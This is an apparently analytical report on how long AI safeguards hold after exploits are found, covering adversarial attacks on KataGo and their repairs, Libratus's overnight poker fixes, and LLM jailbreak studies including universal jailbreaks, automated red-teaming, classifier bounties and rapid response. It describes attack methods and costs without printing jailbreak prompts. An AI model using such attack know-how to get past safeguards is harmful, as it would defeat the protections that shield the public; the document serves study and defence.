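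An ordinary club player probably used the exploit successfully within a few weeks of its disclosure. The bot was a weak version that ran fewer steps than KataGo needs to be superhuman, but a 5-kyu player would normally have had no realistic chance against it. This single win doesn't show that the player could use the exploit reliably. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in the same month, so players were already copying the exploit as the repair began. Others later used it against the programs Sai and FineArt, and Gleave and colleagues link to a video that teaches it. A user in the same forum thread reported that people also seemed to be using it on another Go server.

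Finding this weakness took about a million games and a large amount of computing, but people could use it with some study and ordinary Go skill because they could understand it as an idea. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people usually pick up the idea of cyclic groups quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network needs a great many examples. If the adversary had found only long, exact sequences of moves, people would have had to memorise them, and any change in the program's replies would have made the sequences useless.

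For this kind of weakness, the time to first exploit is a poor guide to how soon others will follow. An operator could see a system go unbeaten for three years, then have only weeks before amateurs were beating it. The difficulty of the search doesn't protect the system for long either, since only one group has to run it and everyone else can read the result.

### Whether Go programs are a special case

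Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A weakness in KataGo alone would have little wider significance. To test whether other programs shared it, the researchers ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still predicting its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo.

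Pelrine did better than the adversary, winning 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 steps per move and also beating it at 100,000. The conditions differed from the adversary's games, so the win rates aren't directly comparable, but Pelrine could adjust his plan when an opponent replied in an unfamiliar way, which the adversary had not been trained to do. Wu set up ring positions for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Keeping a program private therefore gives limited protection if a similar one is public, because an attacker can develop the exploit on the public one.

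The programs Wu tested all combine self-play with convolutional networks, so the fault could still come from that design. He said he had no idea whether a *transformer*, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly, would do better. FAR AI later built a Go program with one and reported in *Adversarial policies in Go* that the original cyclic adversary, again with no extra training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 steps per move. That win rate is small, but it suggests that passing counts from neighbour to neighbour can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of large rings in self-play would affect both designs.

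Rings are not the only weakness of this kind. At about the same time, a DeepMind team trained an attacker against a copy of the company's own Go program, AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 steps of search. Gleave and colleagues describe this as a distinct exploit and consider the two results together strong evidence that the whole approach is vulnerable. However, AlphaZero may not have been superhuman at 800 steps. Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than all of them.

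There is less evidence from outside Go. Earlier attacks of the same type worked against simulated robots, but those robots were not superhuman at anything. The closest comparisons are the Dota 2 and poker bots, which were also strong against their usual opponents but lost to methods they had rarely or never faced. Go programs are therefore probably not unusual in having such weaknesses.

The 14% figure could be too high or too low for a different kind of system, and these experiments don't show which. The attackers could copy KataGo for free, play it as often as they liked, get a clear result from every game and practise on its old versions. Someone attacking a bank's fraud filter could do none of this. But Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin, had trained entirely against an opponent trying to beat it,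 and searched ahead before every move. Many deployed systems have none of these strengths.

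## What happens after a fix, in Go and poker

Wang and colleagues attacked frozen copies of KataGo, but the program itself is still in training, through self-play games that volunteers run on their own computers. In December 2022, the month the cyclic attack became public, David Wu began having a few of these games start from positions with large rings. This is a form of *adversarial training*, or training a system on examples of attacks against it.

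Over the next year and a half, researchers attacked three successive versions of the repaired program and recorded how much computing each attack took. KataGo's history therefore gives some idea of how much time and computing it takes to exploit a system again after a fix.

### KataGo's repairs from 2022 to 2024

Wu wrote the first ring positions by hand, copying the adversary's strategy. Only 0.08% of self-play games started from them, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). As online players found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

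Within five months, adversarial training had defeated the original attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, the KataGo network released in May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. Before the fix, KataGo had lost 97% of its games to the same adversary, even with 4,096 search steps per move.

The attackers then trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

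By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against that month's network. One started from the adapted adversary and won 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. It made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the repairs had left fewer shapes that worked, so the adversary had to specialise.

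They started the other adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It did, and won 91% of games at 512 steps. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. The *superko* rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group that should have died survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

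Wu found that older networks also misjudged these positions. The gift weakness was probably there all along, and a year of training on rings had not fixed it.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the new network. It learned to build bigger, oblong rings and won 56% of games at 65,536 steps.

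| KataGo network | Attack | Further training (GPU-days) | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Adapted ring | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Adapted ring | 1,155 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | About 1,700 | 512 | 91% |
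| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

The bigger ring took much less extra training than earlier attacks, but this doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The adversary with the fixed inner shape had trained against a long series of intermediate networks, which Tseng and colleagues think slowed it down. They also suspect that it had settled by chance on a shape that was hard to improve. Each ring adversary also built on the training of an earlier one, which someone starting from scratch would have had to do too. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the next ring attack took more training to find after each repair.

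The bigger ring also worked against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 steps, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. The weakness therefore existed before February 2024, and the positions Wu added that month didn't cover it.

The dates are known less exactly than the amount of computing. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the attackers' website, includes a game of 4 July 2024 in which Pelrine used the bigger ring by hand, so the attack existed within about two months of the network it was trained to beat and within about five months of the February repair.

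Pelrine learned all three of the later attacks and tried them on the December 2023 network. With the bigger ring, he beat KataGo at 4,096 steps of search after two failed attempts. With the ring that has a fixed inner shape, he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 steps. The gift attack worked for him only at a single step, and he failed with it at 256 and 512. A repair can therefore make exploits harder for people to copy even if automated search still finds them, but the bigger ring was an exception.

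### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's training has continued, and its training site announced strong new networks trained by outside contributors in March and April 2026. In the Go Magic interview, published around the same time, Wu said KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He also called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions.

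He explained that examples can't cover every case because the features of a position can combine in so many ways. The groups in a fight can have different numbers of liberties, some shared and some not. They can have *eyes* (enclosed empty spaces) of different sizes, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Even after a lot of extra training, some unusual combination will still fool the network.

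KataGo has also adopted a new design, with its first major release built on transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from a company that sells game analysis, welcomes the release and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built for Go suggests that changing the design is not a more thorough repair than adding training examples. The original cyclic adversary, after 409 GPU-days of further training, beat that transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. However, the transformer had much less training than KataGo and was only about as strong as the best human players.

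A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared such a network with an ordinary convolutional one, using 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary. They estimated that the mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But the recorded games contain only attacks that worked on an older program, and an adversary that could practise against the mixed network might well find others.

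KataGo's 2026 networks would probably beat the ring attacks of 2022 to 2024 but lose to a newly trained adversary. This is a guess based on the earlier pattern. Neither Wu nor the training site reports a new adversary trained against these networks.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept the share of ring positions small, partly because too much of this training can weaken KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and tried a larger share. They also repeated the cycle quickly to see whether there would eventually be no new attacks to find.

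The researchers began with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo until it stopped improving. It played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the repaired KataGo and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games or used up its computing budget.

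The defences worked well against every attack KataGo had already faced. Each new version soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, at 256 search steps, though it seldom reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because those games were all still in its training data. The final version was still clearly superhuman, but the defences had made it somewhat weaker. It lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo when both used 4,096 steps.

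The last adversary, which trained for longer than most of the others, beat this final version in 59% of games at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries won by capturing rings, varying the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it in ways a person would hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues write that anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had apparently learned a separate defense against each.

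An outside attacker wouldn't have access to the versions from the middle rounds, so Tseng and colleagues took the early adversary that hadn't yet discovered rings and trained it against the final KataGo alone. It won 81% of games at 512 steps. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days in total, under 5% of the computing that went into KataGo. This adversary also learned to make rings, but its rings were full of stones that KataGo could have captured on the next move.

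But the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. Another, which started from the original cyclic attack, won 91% at 512 steps and 5% at 4,096. The original attack had stayed reliable at 4,096 steps, so nine rounds of defence gave KataGo some protection against new attacks, as long as it had time to search deeply.

It is hard to say how long this protection would last. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that also worked against deep search. A stalled attack may be close to a similar breakthrough, or it may never improve. The ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 steps shows that a new adversary could still find a weakness.

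### Why attacks look both cheap and expensive

Tseng and colleagues report that an attack needed less than 5% as much computing as its victim, and that attacks took 18 times as many resources as defences. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things.

The 5% comes from a measure of robustness that they define as the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats a system at some chosen rate. They divide this by the computing used to train the system. For a win rate of 50%, the result can't be higher than 100%, because an attacker could always repeat the system's own training and get an equal opponent, which would win half the games. For the new ring attack the calculation is:

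$$\frac{1{,}401}{28{,}296} \approx 0.05$$

Training the original KataGo took 21,681 of the 28,296 GPU-days. The original cyclic attack took 2,223 and the attacks of the first eight rounds about 4,109, which count towards the total because KataGo trained against them. The defence training itself took only 282 GPU-days over all nine rounds.

The attacks used about 18 times as much compute as the defences, counting only the work done within the rounds and not the compute used to build KataGo. The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total and the defences 282, an average of 568 GPU-days per attack and 31 per defence.

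| What the new attack's 1,401 GPU-days are compared with | GPU-days | Cost of the attack relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| All the computing behind the final KataGo | 28,296 | 5% |
| The defences and the eight rounds of attacks that KataGo trained on | 4,391 | 32% |
| The defences alone | 282 | 5 times as much |

So repairing a known weakness takes little computing, finding a new one takes more, and building a superhuman Go program takes far more than either. The ratio of 18 is approximate because Tseng and colleagues stopped the attacks at different points, partly to save computing. They believe roughly 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack were unnecessary, and without those the ratio would be about 17.

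The ratio favors an operator that can wait. Adversaries search for the weaknesses, and the operator only has to repair them, though it bears the losses until the repair is ready. An operator that can't accept those losses has to do the searching as well as the repairs. The attacker has the easier job in either case, since it needs only one working exploit.

### Claudico and Libratus

Poker gives a more encouraging example. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players bet on hidden cards over four rounds, and a bet can be almost any amount up to all of a player's chips. No program can prepare for every amount, so programs usually prepare for a selection of bet sizes and round any other bet to the nearest one. If a program has prepared for bets of $100 and $200, it treats a bet of $101 as $100, which does little harm. But a bet of $150 may call for a different reply than a bet of $100 or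 $200 would, so an opponent can gain by betting amounts that the program rounds badly.

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015 and lost by about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The margin wasn't quite large enough to rule out luck. But the professionals found weaknesses, including in how Claudico handled unfamiliar bet sizes.

Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, returned in January 2017 with two other specialists to play its successor, Libratus. They had 20 days and a financial incentive to look for weaknesses, since $120,000 of the $200,000 prize money depended on how well each of them did. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of the four players individually.

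Before the match, Libratus had computed a strategy for a simplified game by playing against itself. Brown and Sandholm call this strategy the *blueprint*. Libratus followed it in the first two betting rounds, where it rounded unfamiliar bets. In later rounds, it computed a new strategy during the hand for the exact bet it faced. Rounding was therefore mainly a problem early in a hand, and the overnight repairs addressed those early rounds.

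During each day's play, Libratus recorded which bet sizes its opponents used most in the first betting round. It then chose three sizes that were both common and far from any size in the blueprint, because those were the bets it most often rounded badly. Three was about as many as the available computers could handle in 24 hours.

Overnight, it added each chosen bet size to the simplified game as a new branch and computed how both players should continue. Some calculations also included a standard bet size, so that the solution wouldn't assume that opponents always chose the new one. Others left the standard size out, which was riskier, and it used those results only against an opponent who bet the new size most of the time. In the morning, it added to the blueprint the branches whose calculations had converged well enough. The fix delay for a common bet size could therefore be as short as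 one night.

Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which bets to compute new replies to. The replies themselves should hold up whatever the opponent does next, so a repair prompted by one player also protected it against the others. Replies designed to exploit how these four people played after a $150 bet might have lost to anyone who played differently, or to the same four after they changed their style.

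It isn't clear how much the overnight repairs contributed to the win. Brown and Sandholm's main paper tests the other components but reports no match or test with the repairs switched off. In a small version of poker, recomputing the strategy after an unfamiliar bet, instead of rounding, reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In full poker against an earlier champion program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Libratus with its recalculation in later rounds won by 63 ± 28. These results suggest Libratus would have been a strong player without the overnight repairs.

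Libratus also had a defence that didn't depend on finding particular weaknesses. When it began recalculating a hand, it randomly raised or lowered all its bet sizes by up to 8%. The professionals kept facing slightly different bets, so a reply they had worked out for one size might not suit the next. This may also have slowed their learning, but we can't tell from the match result how much difference it made.

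The evidence from poker is also weaker because nobody has published the results of an automated search against Libratus like the one that found the ring attack in Go. Brown and Sandholm didn't release the full code, because people play this game for money, so outsiders couldn't easily run such a search. Four experts failed to beat Libratus in 20 days, but KataGo might also have looked safe after 20 days against four professionals who didn't know about the ring attack.

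### When a repair lasts

A fix can remove one instance of a weakness or the whole class it belongs to. Testing against the old exploit doesn't show which, because both kinds of fix defeat it. The May 2024 version of KataGo cut one ring attack's win rate from 65% to 3% but still lost most of its games to another.

The rule against passing too early, which stopped the pass attack on KataGo, covers every position in which the attack could work, including those nobody has tried. Nobody could write an equally simple rule for rings of stones, so Wu had to train the network on examples, and it didn't learn the general idea from them.

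Bets in poker have a simpler structure than rings in Go because they differ only in size, so each new size that Libratus added also helped with the sizes near it. If it has prepared for bets of $200 and $400, the worst case between them is a bet of $300, which is $100 away from both. Once Libratus has added $300, no bet in that range is more than $50 from a size it has prepared for. An opponent can switch to $250, but gains less. Repairs to single instances can therefore come close to repairing the whole class if the possible attacks are few or similar enough. In Go, a new ring position can differ from the known ones in many ways at once, and training on one seems to help KataGo only with very similar positions.

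Libratus's recalculation in later rounds went further than its overnight repairs because it could respond to any bet size, including new ones. It still relied on simplifying assumptions about what would happen afterwards, so it reduced exploitability in the small test game but did not eliminate it.

Threshold checks can fail for a related reason. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes software agents that took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot. The defenders first checked whether messages arrived in order and whether the reported positions were plausible, and later limited how quickly some readings could change. One later attack falsified the robot's progress towards its goal slowly enough to stay within those limits. Another kept its false rotation readings just below the defenders' threshold. In 90 test runs with attacks that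 had disrupted the undefended robot, the defended robot reached its goal only 11 times. Each check stopped the attack that prompted it, but the next attacker could learn from the limit how much false data would get through.

Tseng and colleagues think the same approach on a larger scale might solve KataGo's ring problem. Since each repair is easy, a defender could train against a much larger collection of attacks, until the gaps between them were too small to exploit. The hard part is finding enough different attacks. In their nine rounds, the adversary usually settled on one kind of ring and refined it, though a hundred different kinds would have helped the defence more.

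## How long language model safeguards hold

KataGo's developers could tolerate ring attacks for months while they improved their repairs, because the worst result was a lost game of Go. Companies that run chatbots have less time, because the underlying large language models contain enough chemistry, biology and programming knowledge to help someone plan an attack. The companies therefore add *safeguards*. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and many also use *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check the user's messages and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past these safeguards.

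### Why a universal jailbreak takes longer

A single forbidden answer is seldom much use to an attacker, because a harmful project raises many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the *red team* (a group that attacks systems with their owners' permission) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts a model that produces something toxic once with a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful information. Testers call the recipe a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across a class of forbidden requests, such as those about biological weapons. The time to a single forbidden answer is roughly the time to first exploit, and the time to a universal jailbreak is closer to the time to reliable exploit.

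Much of the extra effort comes from having to succeed on every request. Suppose a method works on 80% of forbidden requests, and the tester gets one try at each of ten. If the results are independent, the chance of ten successes is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the method will usually fail the full test. It also has to get past every layer of safeguards each time and produce an answer detailed enough to be useful.

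### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Both were tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes of an expert's time, and jailbreaking the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

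In the ten-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour test required discovering a new attack. The second model's developer had evidently blocked the known attacks, which is a real improvement, but the figures don't show that new weaknesses had become 40 times harder to find. AISI also doesn't name the models, so they may come from different companies.

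Differences within a single year were about as large. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI explains that companies often build a classifier for only one subject, which leaves the others with weaker protection. Davies also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 15 times easier to jailbreak. Their users can switch off the added safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers.

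A more capable model does not automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a standard ability test with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the main factor was how much work the company had put into its defences.

In 2026 the same team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The year before, getting past the safeguards on some subjects other than biology had taken only minutes. This suggests that OpenAI had strengthened its defences against hacking requests, although the tests may have differed in other ways.

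Six or seven hours is still less than a day's work for specialists. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but that difficulty protects a system only until somebody publishes one, as the ten-minute test shows.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two larger tests of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the classifiers. It wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and Claude used it to generate many sample requests and answers. Anthropic then varied the samples' language and style and trained the classifiers on them.

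For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, about 16 hours each, and nobody succeeded. The abstract of the accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the stronger result that nobody found a method that worked on even most of the questions.

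This early version was harder to jailbreak because it also refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic therefore revised the system until its refusal rate on ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's. The revised system used 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

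The public could attack a system with these classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held over 300,000 chats. All 339 people Anthropic counted passed the first level, but only four passed the eighth. Only one of those four had a method that Anthropic judged universal. A second method was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions.

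Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and all four successes came on the sixth and seventh. If people had worked equally hard each day and succeeded at random, the chance of this would be under 1%. The participants may have been learning, but clearing eight levels also takes time, and the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes Anthropic announced on the third day probably drew more effort.

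The revised system may have been no weaker than the prototype. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of testing, and at that rate testers would have had a 44% chance of finding none in the bounty's 3,000 hours. Although the bounty lasted eight times as long as the challenge, testers spent a similar number of hours on each system.

AISI's figure of seven hours counts only the time of the expert team that succeeded, while Anthropic's 3,700 hours is the total for everyone in its public challenge, including the 335 people who didn't finish. The average participant in the challenge spent about 11 hours, more than AISI's experts spent on either of their two models. Much of the crowd's time probably went on repeating what others had already tried.

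Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, held up better in testing before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours testing the model. They found no universal jailbreak for its hacking safeguards, though Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one. Anthropic gives only a combined total for the hours, so it is unclear how many came from testers as skilled as AISI's.

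### What automated attackers find

Programs can now do much of this searching. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured on the A100 data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, or 13 times as many as the final cyclic attack on KataGo, which ran on a slower chip. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

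FAR AI, which helped find the ring attack in Go, has estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using a toolkit that automatically combines known attack components. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

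An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The first two figures are more informative than the last, which is only a lower bound for one set of tools. The researchers also held back some attacks and estimated prices for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, but the difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large for these details to explain. People who want a harmful answer can try several models, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only from what models with weaker safeguards can't provide.

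An automated attacker can succeed often while exploring very little. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden requests, the defender answered, and a third model judged whether the attack had worked. Training then made each attack more or less likely according to this score, slightly simplified:

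$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *r̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of *r* over the 16 attacks on the same request. If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A new method that succeeds scores no higher than a successful near-copy of an old one, so the scoring doesn't reward variety.

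Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the average distance between attacks on the same request. A value of 50% means the attacks were half as far apart as before training. One defender stayed unchanged, while the others trained on successful attacks after every second iteration. All success rates below are against the original defender.

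| Training arrangement | Variety left after 12 iterations | Variety left after 24 | Attacks succeeding after 12 | Attacks succeeding after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 50% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Updated defender | 89% | 55% | 50% | 84% |
| Updated defender, attacker's learning rate halved | 99.5% | 70.5% | 16% | 53% |

Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but didn't prevent it. By the last few iterations, more than 80% of the attacks on either the frozen defender or the one updated at the normal rate began with the same four words. Part of the measured decline in variety came from attacks getting longer. Tava also ran each arrangement only once, with small models. But in the middle of training, measured variety typically differed by only about 7 percentage points among three earlier runs, so the 39-point gap after 12 iterations is probably not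 due to chance.

A thousand successful attacks may therefore all exploit the same weakness, as the ring attacks in Go did. An operator who fixes that weakness and sees the attacks stop has learned little about the methods the attacker had stopped trying.

### Rapid response

Since some jailbreaks will get through, an operator can try to block each one soon after it appears. In *rapid response*, the operator watches for new attacks, generates many examples similar to the few it has caught, and trains the safeguards on all of them. The generated examples are meant to help the safeguards block the same attack when it is worded differently.

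In 2025, Anthropic said it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and update the classifiers if it discovered a weakness. It generates the classifiers' training data from a written list of principles, so it can add a new kind of attack to the data without first collecting thousands of real cases. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during its public challenge, so the challenge measured how long a system lasts without updates.

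Fable 5 was repaired in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. By 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government knew of their report and had barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

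By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day. The fix therefore came about 18 days after the government's order, including time spent reviewing the evidence with officials. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. If every repair adds to these false alarms, an operator can't keep making repairs indefinitely.

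The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Rapid response depends on whether the repair also works against an attacker who changes the method after seeing it fail. KataGo's repairs often failed against such attackers.

Tava's experiment gives some indication, though it tested a simpler kind of repair, in which each update trained the defender on up to 64 successful attacks without generating similar ones. The defender learned the preferred answers to those attacks almost perfectly, but near the end of training the attacker still succeeded in 57 to 65% of its attempts against the updated defender.

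Tava also found that attacks resembling earlier successes kept their advantage after an update. In the first 12 iterations, they succeeded about 14 percentage points more often than other attacks just after an update, and about 13 points more often when the defender hadn't changed. If the updates had also protected well against similar attacks, this advantage should have shrunk.

The updates may have helped a little, since attack success rates in the middle of training were usually 3 to 11 points lower than against the frozen defender. They were also very short, and longer training on many generated variants might work better. Automated attackers tend to stay close to what has worked, which should in principle help rapid response because their next attack is likely to resemble the last. But the repair has to cover those similar attacks, and training on the caught examples alone apparently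 doesn't achieve this. An operator should expect a quick repair to delay attackers for some time, and should test the repair with an attacker that can adapt.

### How far the comparison with games holds

People have to decide what counts as defeating a chatbot, whereas a game of Go has a clear result. A method that works on 80% of requests passes FAR AI's three-quarters test but would usually fail Anthropic's test of ten questions. Even with fixed rules, the answers have to be judged. An automated grader did this in the public challenge, and Anthropic later found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of its results. The grader also helped the attackers, because they could see immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out.

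Arguments about Fable 5 show that whether a safeguard has failed depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration that had worried the government. It also called the bypass minor, saying that the jailbreak unlocked only tasks the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the results with other models is a sensible way to test whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new.

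In another case that month, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere.

After these disputes, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. The last two affect how quickly a discovery becomes a practical danger, which the time to first exploit doesn't measure. The scale could make future tests easier to compare, but the published times from 2025 and 2026 follow several different standards.

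A chatbot's operator also has more control over access to its system than KataGo's developers have. It can close suspicious accounts or, as with Fable 5, shut off the model. Ordinary users couldn't search for jailbreaks in Fable 5 during its 19-day suspension, so those days shouldn't count as time that its safeguards held. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run, so these models are the closest match to the frozen programs in the Go experiments.

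No public record of attacks on chatbots is nearly as complete as OpenAI's count of games in Arena. Criminals have no reason to report a working jailbreak, and even authorised testers publish only part of what they find. UK AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, but gives only the combined result. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of one system that AISI's team had broken. Operators can search their own logs, but they have to recognise attacks that their safeguards missed. As with software flaws, the first published jailbreak may come well after the first successful one. A test that finds nothing gives a lower bound on how long safeguards hold, but only against the people and methods in that test.

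## Military countermeasures from 1940 to 1973

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline while it worked on a repair, but an air force at war has to keep flying, and everything it does to protect itself gives the enemy something new to study. A *countermeasure* is a device or tactic that one side adopts to defeat the other side's device or tactic. Some of the best-known cycles of countermeasures come from radio and radar, where a small technical change could determine how many crews returned.

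A full cycle of countermeasures has several dates: when one side first used a device, when the other side noticed, worked out the cause, changed its tactics, and fielded new equipment, and when the first side replied. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009), a historian's study of how armed forces learn while fighting, gives many of these dates for the Second World War.

### German beams over Britain

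Bomber crews in 1940 could seldom find a target at night. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, guided its crews with *Knickebein*, a pair of radio beams sent from the Continent. A pilot on the first beam heard a steady tone, which changed to dots if he strayed to one side and dashes if he strayed to the other. The second beam crossed the first near the target and marked when to drop the bombs.

British intelligence had hints of the German radio beams from prisoners and crashed bombers in the spring of 1940. On the night of 21 June, an RAF aircraft sent to search for the beams found them. For the first jammers, technicians took hospital machines that warmed patients' tissue with radio waves and retuned them to transmit noise on the German frequencies. Better jammers were working by September, according to Murray, so the British had useful equipment less than three months after confirming that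 the beams existed.

German crews soon knew that the beams were unreliable. Murray quotes R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the British search, on a story then going round the Luftwaffe. In the story, crews kept using Knickebein for two more months, although it was almost useless, because nobody wanted to tell the Luftwaffe's chief, Hermann Göring. The story is hearsay, but it shows that an opponent's front-line troops can notice a problem before those who can order a change do.

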